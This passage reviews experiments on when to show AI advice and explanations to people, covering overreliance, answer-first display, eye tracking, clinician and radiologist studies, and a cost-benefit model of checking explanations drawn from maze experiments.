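Chen and colleagues controlled how the reasoning appeared but did not report how closely people read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) began the study in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* assuming that participants would read every explanation in detail. When the data showed otherwise, they dropped their original questions and investigated what people had done instead.

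Spillner and colleagues asked 283 participants to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a table of the student's grades, credits, family background and finances, made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which factors had counted most, shown with coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text. Another 150 people saw the suggestion immediately. This analysis excludes them because they made no first choice, so it can't compare the two timings either.

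Participants got 65.5% of cases right on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion. The median time for the final choice was 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

In the second round of data collection, one explanation also contained a hidden instruction to pick the clearly wrong option, and 87% of participants did not follow it. The test was very strict. It came on the easiest case, where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Those who did notice the instruction had to go against the data, the AI and their own answer, and might reasonably have taken it for a mistake. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the test was too well hidden to show who was taking the task seriously.

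The time spent on each case is more informative. People took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to have saved their attention for disagreements, which is an efficient way to catch the AI's mistakes when the person is right. It doesn't help when both have made the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to prompt a closer look. Answer-first display may even encourage this habit, because people can see at once whether the AI agrees with them and decide whether to read on. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people do much the same even when they don't record a first choice, since they often form a quick opinion anyway.

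People were right in 75.1% of final choices made in under two seconds and 66.8% of those that took over 20 seconds. But people probably take longer on hard cases, so this doesn't mean that reading the explanation was useless or harmful.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They still rejected correct advice about half the time.

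### Slow first answers and resistance to the AI

The longer participants took over their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Spillner and colleagues report that each doubling of the time reduced the odds of switching by 18%, but this may overstate the effect. Other figures in their analysis suggest that they used natural logarithms. If so, the 18% reduction applies when the time is multiplied by about 2.7, and a doubling reduces the odds by about 13%. Starting from the average switching rate of 42.9%, a doubling would lower the rate to about 38% if the odds fall by 18%, or about 40% if they fall by 13%.

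Spillner and colleagues think people became attached to answers they had thought about. They ask whether answer-first designs therefore increase underreliance as well as reducing overreliance.

But the link is a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to take. Someone might be slow on a case because she has found a telling detail in the table, and then keep her answer because of that detail. People who work carefully might also be more sceptical of AI in general. The statistical model allows for some people switching more than others and for some cases producing more switches, but it can't rule out explanations that involve a particular person's view of a particular case. The researchers also looked for the pattern only after their original plan had failed, so it needs testing on new data.

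One result suggests attachment. First choices were about equally accurate however long they took, at 65.4% for those under two seconds and 64.6% for those over 20 seconds. If slow answers were no better than fast ones, people had no good reason to defend them more. But if the slow answers were mostly to hard cases, the extra time may have helped by raising accuracy on those cases to the level of the easy ones.

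An experiment could settle the question by having some people study each case for five seconds before their first answer and others for 30, then showing everyone the same advice. If the extra time made people resist right and wrong advice equally, attachment to their first answer would be the better explanation. If it made them resist mainly wrong advice, the extra time would have improved their judgement.

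### What viewing time and eye movements reveal

Very short viewing times are good evidence that someone hasn't checked an explanation, because nobody can read a paragraph and test it against a table of data in two seconds. Long times are harder to interpret. Spillner and colleagues measured the total time between the advice and the final click, which could include reading, looking back at the table, hesitating or doing something else. A long written explanation also takes more time than a few highlights, even when people read both passively.

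When text appears word by word, the measured response time also depends on when timing starts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* measures it from the moment the full text is on screen. Someone who reads along and decides before the text is complete would seem to have spent almost no time on the decision.

Researchers can instead ask about the explanation's content, as Tsuchiya and Baba did. Someone who picks out the right features has found them, but may not have considered whether they were good reasons. Spillner and colleagues also point out that any test of attention may change how attentive people are.

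Eye tracking can be less disruptive and shows where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the median share of viewing time on that part of the screen from 18.8% to 23.7%. But the explanations gave people more to look at, so they might have looked longer without checking anything.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors who also answered first. The doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw an AI's recommended doses alongside four explanations and could change their prescriptions. For two of the patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

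The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was dangerous (962 times on average) than when it was safe (704). Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They also looked at each explanation slightly more often (94 times, against 75), but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. Reading the explanations more closely might not have helped much anyway, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or dangerous.

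How much the doctors looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was. There was also no strong evidence that doctors who looked more were more influenced by the AI. These results are a reason not to use questionnaires to find out what people read, or gaze to measure how much they were persuaded.

Looking back and forth between the advice and the evidence is a better sign of inspection, because comparing the two usually requires it. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) counted these eye movements in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Their 56 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, which was wrong on six of the images. With the recommendation already visible, half the participants could also press a button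 to open an on-demand rationale, a card that named the region to check and the signs to look for.

When the AI was wrong, people with the button shifted their gaze between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, against 6.04 for people without it. They also spent longer looking at the X-ray (5.12 seconds against 4.26) and rejected the wrong advice a little more often (56.5% of cases against 51.2%). Han and colleagues do not treat the difference in rejections as evidence of better diagnosis, and they caution that frequent looking back could reflect uncertainty or a demanding screen as well as checking.

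Han and colleagues separately recorded whether people zoomed in on the image, inspected part of it or opened the card. When the advice was wrong, people with the button rejected it in 56.5% of cases. They did so after one of these actions in 25.0% of cases, which leaves 31.5% in which they rejected it without any recorded check. More than half of the correct rejections would therefore not have shown up in a log of such actions, probably because people could see the X-ray without clicking on anything. In another 12.5% of cases, people made a recorded check but still accepted the wrong advice.

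Self-selection complicates these measures too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could open the evidence for a claim alongside the AI's verdict. They relied on the AI less when they used the evidence than when they didn't. The evidence may have made them more critical, but people who already doubt a verdict also have more reason to look at the evidence.

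None of these measures directly shows whether someone tested a rationale. To find out, researchers need cases where testing it would change the answer, such as when the rationale has a flaw that a careful reader could find.

### Do long experiments cause the inattention?

The experiments themselves might be making people careless. Participants often judge dozens of similar cases in a row, and many may get bored. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that studies reporting overreliance commonly use 20 to 50 tasks. The nutrition experiment had 26 tasks, and Chen and colleagues used 40 candidates and asked for two answers on each.

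Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. The AI's prediction appeared immediately, above the biography, and was wrong once in every five tasks. Some participants did all the tasks in a single session, while others did ten sessions of five tasks, at least an hour apart. In each group, some saw highlighted words as an explanation and others saw only the prediction.

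People became less careful as they went on. By the regression estimates, those in a single session accepted about 47% of the wrong predictions in the first block of five tasks and about 60% in the last. Their time per task fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. Practice alone could explain the faster times, but not why people accepted more wrong predictions.

If fatigue were the cause, short sessions should have helped, but they showed no clear benefit. One analysis found significantly more overreliance in the short sessions, and another found no significant difference. The only group whose overreliance didn't rise over time had short sessions and no explanations, but with 47 people in four groups, this could easily be noise. The short sessions may not have been restful, since participants complained about how many there were. Zhang and colleagues don't settle on a cause. People may have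 been tired, or they may have come to trust the AI more as they used it, which would also happen outside an experiment.

Even if long series of cases do cause inattention, the results could still apply to work such as screening job applications or routine scans, where people also see one similar case after another.

Task length is also a poor explanation for what Spillner and colleagues found. Their participants judged only 15 students, and they took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. They evidently had attention to spare and chose to give more of it to the disagreements.

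The objection applies more strongly to the hiring experiment, because personality fit always came in the second half. If people rely on an AI more as a series goes on, all three groups may have agreed with it too often by then. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, unless reading the same kind of argument 40 times tires people more than watching a spinner. Chen and colleagues could have checked whether timing mattered by giving some participants the private fact from the start.

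## Clinicians who judge before or after seeing AI advice

Most participants in the experiments so far were doing an unfamiliar task. Professionals know more and have working habits that a new screen can disrupt, so results from lay participants who answered first may not apply to them. Two studies of trained diagnosticians had conflicting results. Veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's answers late rarely changed their own and were, if anything, slightly less accurate than colleagues who saw them immediately. Physicians who saw an AI's advice late made better diagnoses and were better at telling good advice from bad.

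### Dog X-rays with flags but no reasons

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI system gave a confidence percentage for every finding and flagged any that reached 60% with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise them.

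The experiment therefore moved a recommendation and a confidence score. Neither group saw a rationale, so the results can't show when to display one.

| | Immediate display | Answer-first display |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses matching the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings marked present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
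| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

The "clearer findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. For every finding, they treated the majority view of the 10 to 13 specialists who had labelled each image earlier as the correct answer.

By that standard the AI was 94% accurate, better than either group. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of skill here, because only about 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%. The two groups also differed little on more informative measures. They missed 16% and 17% of the findings that were present, and only 42% and 39% of the findings they marked as present actually were.

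Since each finding has only two possible answers, the last two rows of the table also give the rates of overreliance and underreliance. With immediate display, radiologists accepted 38% of the wrong advice and rejected 4% of the right advice. With answer-first display, they accepted 34% and rejected 6%. The break-even formula gives 4/6, so delay would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than 67% of the time. When the AI is right 94% of the time, immediate display yields about 1.6 more correct findings per hundred. But the standard errors are about as large as the differences, so these figures illustrate the tradeoff without measuring it precisely.

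The 60% threshold allowed a sharper test, because findings that score 59% and 61% are much alike but only the second gets a flag. With immediate display, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. With answer-first display, they marked 25% and 40%. In a fit across all findings, the jump at the threshold was 24 points with immediate display and 11 with answer-first display (p < .01 for the difference).

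The flag probably accounts for little of the 11-point jump. After seeing the AI's output, the answer-first group added only 47 of roughly 1,160 flagged findings. Unless most of those 47 were just above the threshold, much of the jump must have existed before anyone saw a flag. The 13-point gap between the two jumps is therefore a better estimate of the effect of showing the flag immediately.

Fogliato and colleagues call this effect anchoring. It came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. Radiologists with immediate display marked 76% of the flagged non-critical findings as present, compared with 65% for those with answer-first display. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists examined critical findings carefully enough that a flag made little difference. However, the researchers chose to compare critical and non-critical findings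 only after seeing their main results.

### Physicians who thought aloud

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to think aloud as they diagnosed cases. In one condition, physicians gave an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. In another, they saw the advice along with the clinical information, and in a third they had no AI.

Physicians diagnosed most accurately when they answered before seeing the AI's advice and least accurately without AI. Calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy, followed the same order. Physicians who answered first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis.

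The physicians' spoken thoughts suggest why. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice processed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. This is direct evidence that a delay can change how people use a rationale, which was only an assumption in the nutrition experiment. But the recommendation was delayed too, so this is not evidence for delaying the rationale alone.

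Thinking aloud may itself have helped. Explaining a diagnosis while forming it is demanding, and a physician who has just done so may be unusually well prepared to question the AI's reasons. People also have more to say about reasons that conflict with an answer they have already given, and some of what they say could be an attempt to defend that answer. But defending their answers would not by itself have made the physicians better at telling right advice from wrong.

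The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. If a radiologist finds nothing in a lung and the AI flags it, she learns only that the AI disagrees, whereas the AI's reasons can direct her to something she missed. Rechecking 33 findings after finishing an image is also more tedious than reconsidering one diagnosis.

### A trial with a language model

Late advice had a better chance in a newer trial than it did with the radiologists, because the AI discussed its answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. In one arm, 27 physicians saw the AI's possible diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered with conventional resources and then consulted the AI. In both arms, the system then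 compared the two sets of answers, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. The trial therefore varied when physicians first used the whole assistant, rather than the timing of its explanations alone.

Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's advice before answering, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without AI. The 3-point difference was not significant, and the plausible range ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 8 in favour of seeing the advice first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

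The AI may have contributed more than the physicians to making late advice less useful. In the answer-first arm, the AI usually received the physician's answers before producing its own analysis. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of answer-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. They call this the AI anchoring on the clinician. If they are right, late advice was less useful partly because it contained fewer new ideas. A designer could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

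The 3% figure is also a reason to doubt that physicians who saw the AI's list first simply copied it.

### What a recorded first reading does

A provisional reading records what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice, so it can be compared with the final answer. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's output led clinicians to change 70 of 10,560 findings. In the language-model trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the advice appeared. If a hospital showed the advice immediately, it would have no earlier reading to compare and would have trouble finding out which clinicians the AI was helping and which it was misleading.

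Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show that such a record can reveal eight patterns. They extend the four-outcome table by adding cases in which the person and the AI agreed, such as when someone abandons a right answer that the AI also gave.

How much time answering first adds is less clear. In the X-ray experiment, the groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that a difference of more than a minute could have gone undetected. In the language-model trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 when the AI did, a 9% difference that was not significant. Six physicians in the answer-first arm had not followed the instructions on every case. Excluding them raised that arm's average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant, but removing people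 from only one arm weakens the comparison. Physicians who answered first also completed fewer cases each (3.4 against 4.0). These results suggest that answering first adds a modest amount of time to a long written case, but the effect for an X-ray remains uncertain.

Delaying the AI's advice can feel slower even when it adds no measured time. When asked whether the AI had made them faster, the radiologists who answered before seeing its advice gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 with immediate display. They also found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% with immediate display, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .11).

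The more serious worry is that recording a wrong answer makes people cling to it. The radiologists who answered first seem to have done this, since they revised only 5% of the findings on which they initially disagreed with the AI. They probably should have revised more, because the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements that remained. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 percentage points more accurate. Each finding had two possible answers, so one side was right in every disagreement. That means the AI was right on about 7.5 of those 11 points and the radiologists on about 3.5.

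But the share is almost the same for radiologists who saw the advice immediately. They disagreed with the AI on 9% of findings and were 3 points less accurate than it was, so the AI was right in two-thirds of those disagreements. These radiologists had recorded no first answer to defend, so much of the resistance seems to be a general reluctance to follow this AI. Commitment to a first answer can explain only the extra disagreement in the answer-first group.

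Inattention could explain that part too. The radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it. When they had marked a finding that the AI did not flag, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% with immediate display. They may have been more confident in their own answers, or they may not have looked closely enough to be troubled by the disagreement.

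The physicians in the other two studies did not stick to their first answers as the radiologists did. In the language-model trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps changed in more than 40% of the answer-first cases, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. The radiologists made 70 revisions, which could have affected at most 22% of their images. Yin and colleagues found that physicians who had committed to a diagnosis gained more from good advice that contradicted it.

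Clinicians might become more attached to their own judgements with seniority. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, starts from the idea that late advice leads people to compare it with their own judgement and makes contradictions stand out. On this view, contradiction threatens senior experts in particular, because their standing depends on making decisions independently. However, the junior and senior physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were mostly willing to revise their judgements.

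### Second readers and concurrent readers

The question of when to show a computer's advice arose in radiology long before the current generation of AI. Older detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan, such as possible tumours on a mammogram. It can show these marks from the start (concurrent use) or only after the radiologist has examined the scan unaided (second-reader use). Second-reader use resembles answer-first display, except that the radiologist may not have to record anything before turning on the marks.

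Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, compared the modern equivalents, human-first and AI-first protocols. In one experiment, 12 radiologists read 240 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Each radiologist gave a tentative diagnosis before seeing the AI's on half the scans and saw the AI's diagnosis at once on the other half. For 60 of the 120 scans in each half, the AI's diagnosis came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. The design therefore includes a condition missing from the nutrition experiment, in which the AI's advice is delayed and comes without an explanation.

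In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One group gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's diagnosis with the trace. Both groups saw a written explanation only after they had given a diagnosis with the AI's answer in view.

Across the two experiments, Cabitza and colleagues found that AI-first protocols led to more accurate diagnoses than human-first protocols, clinicians alone or the AI alone. The simulated systems were wrong on 20% and 30% of cases, so the advantage of AI-first protocols was not limited to a highly accurate AI.

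Explanations had no effect or a harmful one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that late advice fails only when it comes without reasons, because a heat map shows where to look without giving an argument, and 40% of the written explanations were deliberately wrong or not fully relevant.

The group's later paper, *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025), compared protocols on four medical tasks. Immediate display was best only for heart traces, where it reached 82% accuracy. For MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), the best protocol never showed clinicians the AI's advice. If the AI disagreed with the first clinician, a second clinician judged the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority answer stood. The AI therefore could not sway either clinician, as it could if a clinician were shown its advice only when it disagreed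 with her.

Answer-first display was not the best protocol on any of the four tasks. The winning protocol used a second clinician for doubtful cases, so some of its accuracy may come from that extra reading rather than from hiding the advice. A clinic would also have to pay for the extra time.

The most recent evidence still doesn't support withholding AI advice until clinicians have made their own diagnosis. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared specialists who diagnosed first and then reviewed a language model's suggestions with specialists who had the suggestions while they worked. The second group did about as well, and in some cases better.

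Radiologists don't simply accept the first reading they see. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms after a first reading by either a human colleague or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, but the AI's own readings were also less accurate than the human ones (80.8% against 85.0%). The experiment tests how strongly an early opinion influences radiologists. It didn't vary when that opinion appeared, so it leaves open whether delaying it would help.

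### Hiding the model's output from accountants

Despite these mixed results, designers are proposing that people in other professions also answer before they see AI advice. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) set out a procedure for accountants who work with a language model in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*. The accountant records an independent estimate before seeing the model's output. She then sees the output with links to its sources, checks its evidence and reasoning, and writes a conclusion that explains which advice she accepted and which she rejected.

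When a bank estimates its losses on a set of loans, anyone can check the calculation by repeating it once the assumptions have been approved. Whether to adjust the total because managers dispute an economic forecast is a matter of judgement, and several answers may be defensible. If the accountant records her view before seeing the model's advice, a reviewer can tell whether the advice changed it. That record is valuable even if it doesn't improve the estimate, because someone must sign the result and answer for it.

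Huang and colleagues keep these two purposes apart. Their design requires a responsible human signatory, but they treat whether an independent estimate improves judgement as an empirical question. They warn that accountants can anchor on their own first error and that compulsory checks can become a ritual. They also cite experiments in which auditors were already averse to AI advice, and a checkpoint could lead such auditors to reject more good advice. Their own tests cover how consistently two people classified 20 invented cases and whether the software recorded the steps in the right order. They have not yet tested the procedure on accountants.

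## The maze experiments: the cost of checking an explanation

People in several of the earlier experiments spent little time on the AI's output, perhaps because checking it was more work than it was worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tests this idea in five studies, in which 731 online participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze. The recommendation and any rationale appeared immediately, so the studies varied the effort of checking but not the timing.

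### Hard to solve, easy to check

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one that connected to the start. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people solved alone in pilot tests. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

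Some participants saw only the suggested exit, so they could check it only by solving the maze. Others saw one of four explanations:

| Explanation | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Highlights | A line along the AI's whole path |
| Written | The path in words ("left, up, right, up...") |
| Incomplete | A line that stopped where the path hit a wall |
| Salient | A line that turned blue after crossing a wall |

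When the path was highlighted, a participant could follow the line and check whether it crossed a wall. Written directions described the same path, but she had to trace it step by step. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the research, describes checking the written directions as no simpler than solving the maze oneself.

Participants first practised with feedback on their answers. They then worked without feedback on either 30 easy and medium mazes, six of which the AI got wrong, or 15 hard mazes, three of which it got wrong. Except where the researchers varied the reward, everyone was paid a flat $4, with no bonus for correct answers.

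### What happened to overreliance

The paper's tables give differences on the scale of its statistical model, apparently log-odds. They can't be differences in percentage points, because one interval reaches 153. The table below converts them into odds ratios. A ratio of 5.7 means that someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without an explanation would accept about 15% of them with one.

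| Study | Mazes | Comparison | Ratio of the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium, easy | Medium against easy, no explanation | 53 | 13–240 |
| 1 | Easy | No explanation against highlights | 1.2 | 0.2–8.8 |
| 1 | Medium | No explanation against highlights | 2.5 | 0.7–8.0 |
| 1 | Hard | No explanation against highlights | 5.7 | 2.4–16 |
| 2 | Medium | Written against highlights | 5.1 | 1.7–16 |
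| 2 | Hard | Written against highlights | 5.1 | 2.0–13 |
| 3 | Hard | No explanation against incomplete | 28 | 3.7–210 |
| 4 | Hard | 1-cent against 50-cent bonus | 2.5 | 1.5–4.3 |
| 4 | Hard | No explanation against highlights | 12 | 5.6–29 |

Study 1 varied maze difficulty. Without an explanation, people accepted far more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlights clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, they also raised overall accuracy on those mazes, which cognitive forcing had not done in the nutrition experiment.

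Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help with hard tasks and make no difference with easy ones. The evidence that they make no difference with easy tasks is weak. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect found on hard ones, and a rough calculation from the two intervals is consistent with highlights working equally well on both. People also accepted few wrong suggestions on easy mazes, so there was little overreliance for an explanation to reduce.

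Study 2 varied how difficult the explanation was. People accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlights, and written directions did no better than no explanation. However, the researchers recruited 170 new people for the written condition and compared them with the highlights group from Study 1. People were not randomly assigned to these two conditions, so some of the gap could come from differences between the groups.

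Study 3 added the incomplete and salient explanations, again with new participants. Nobody who saw the salient version accepted a wrong suggestion, but that group had only 15 people, who faced about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate might be a few per cent. The result also depends on the line turning blue only when the AI was wrong, which signalled the error as well as explaining the suggestion. A real system that could detect its own errors so reliably could correct them before anyone saw them.

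In Study 4, 114 participants earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, but this fiftyfold increase had a smaller effect than adding highlights did. People working for the 1-cent bonus may already have wanted to do well for other reasons.

Study 5 measured how much people valued an explanation rather than how often they overrelied on the AI. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer rose or fell with each choice to find the point where a person valued both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. In medium mazes, 19 credits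 were worth about 1.9 cents.

These values are approximate. Under the formula printed in the paper, the offer to a person who chose the explanation twice would fall from 50 credits to 25 and then rise to 37.5, but the text describes an offer that keeps falling. If the software followed the formula, the values understate how much the participants who most wanted the explanation would have given up for it.

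### The cost-benefit model

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a choice between three strategies. A person can solve the maze alone, check the AI's answer, or simply accept it. Each strategy has some chance of producing the right answer and some cost in time and effort. She takes the one with the highest value, which can be written as

value = chance of being right × reward − cost.

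She need not do this sum consciously, and the reward can include professional pride or the wish to avoid harm as well as money.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes no effort and earns 8 cents on average. The other figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| | Solve alone | Check the explanation | Accept | Best strategy |
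|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlights | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 8 | Solve or check |
| Hard maze, written directions | 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 8 | Accept |
| Hard maze, highlights | 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 | 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 | 8 | Check |

On the easy maze, she would find the answer without the explanation. On the hard maze with written directions, checking takes so much work that she does better to accept the AI's answer, even though it is wrong a fifth of the time. Highlights change her choice because they make checking much less work than solving the maze.

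The model may also explain earlier failures. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, which may have been too easy for explanations to help. The experiment also used harder questions from a law school admission test, but the explanations may have been as difficult as the questions. These are interpretations after the fact, since nobody in that experiment measured the effort of doing the task or of checking the explanations.

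### Is overreliance a bias or a choice?

The model is a response to the view that overreliance is an unavoidable result of how people think. *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, an earlier workshop paper (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), traces that view to theories in which explanations increase trust, anchor people to the AI's answer or demand effort that people dislike.

Several of the maze results fit both views. Someone who struggles with a large maze might accept a wrong answer because solving the maze isn't worth the effort, or because she is unsure and so easier to sway. The salient explanation doesn't help decide between the views either, since under both, people would probably reject an answer that the screen marks as wrong.

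The effect of the bonus is better evidence, because paying people more for correct answers would not reduce overreliance if it were unavoidable. But dual-process theory also allows people to think harder when they have a reason to, so this result counts only against the strictest version of the bias view.

The most informative comparison is between written directions and highlights, which showed the same path at the same time, though the directions took more work to check. If explanations increased overreliance just by being there, people should have accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with no explanation. An exploratory analysis found no such increase. However, a list of directions is a poor test of persuasion because it doesn't read like an argument.

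Even in this comparison, the overreliance results don't show whether people chose to check the explanation or noticed the error by accident. A bright line through a wall may catch the eye of someone who had no intention of checking. Study 5 comes closer to showing a choice, because people gave up pay for explanations that were easier to use, but it measured their preferences and not what they did with the explanations.

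Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, did not detectably change the effect of highlights on hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that it would, and one would expect people who enjoy thinking to mind the effort of checking less. In an exploratory analysis of medium mazes, highlights did make less difference to people high in the trait.

### Few tasks are like mazes

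A maze is hard to solve, but a proposed path is easy to check because any path that crosses a wall is wrong. Few of the decisions in earlier sections are as easy to check. For example, an explanation can accurately describe a job candidate's experience without settling whether to hire them.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only if it lets a person verify the AI's answer. By this standard, even a faithful description of the AI's reasoning may be useless to the person deciding. Fok also argues that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify, which would limit what better design can achieve. Similarly, Vasconcelos says in the Stanford article that developers have few techniques whose output takes substantially less work to verify than the task itself.

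An experiment with noisy photographs supports this limit. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to identify objects, first alone and then with an AI's answer. In one of the two sessions, a heat map also showed which parts of the photograph had influenced the AI. The researchers used brain recordings to estimate how hard each decision was for each person. People overrelied on the AI more when the decision was hard, as in the mazes, but the heat maps had no significant effect on either easy or hard decisions.

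The results may differ because the decisions were hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, while a blurry photograph has several plausible answers. A heat map shows where to look but doesn't prove that the shape is a dog. With only 34 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues first registered two studies with a different task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the passage containing the AI's answer highlighted. The effects appeared small, and the researchers stopped early. They suspect that even the long version of the task was too easy, because many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. That explanation fits the model, but the successful results still come from a task chosen after another had failed.

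### Adding the cost of opening a rationale

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not vary when the explanation appeared. The following extension of their model to timing is this reference's own. Suppose that the AI's recommendation is already on screen and the person would accept it unless she checked. She checks the rationale if

chance that checking corrects the answer × reward > access cost + checking cost.

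The chance on the left is a net figure. If checking would correct 12 answers in 100 but lead her to abandon 2 right ones, the chance is 0.1.

With a chance of 0.1 and a reward of 10 cents, checking is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 cent. Suppose checking takes 0.9 cents' worth of effort. If the rationale is already on screen, she checks it, because 1 is more than 0.9. If opening it takes a click and a short wait that add another 0.2 cents' worth of effort, the total is 1.1 cents and she leaves it closed.

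Making the rationale visible does not always change what she does:

| Checking cost | Rationale already on screen | Rationale behind a button (0.2 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cents | Checks | Checks |
| 0.9 cents | Checks | Doesn't check |
| 3 cents | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |

In the last row, the rationale might be a long set of written directions. Removing the button saves 0.2 cents, but checking still costs three times what it is worth. To make checking worthwhile, a designer would need to cut its cost by more than 2 cents, for instance by drawing the path on the maze.

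The button changes her decision only when the checking cost is between 0.8 and 1 cent. That range is as wide as the access cost, so a small obstacle changes behaviour only in cases that were already close. If many cases are close, removing the obstacle could still help a lot. If the reward were 50 cents, checking would be worth 5 cents, and she would check in every row of the table, with or without the button.

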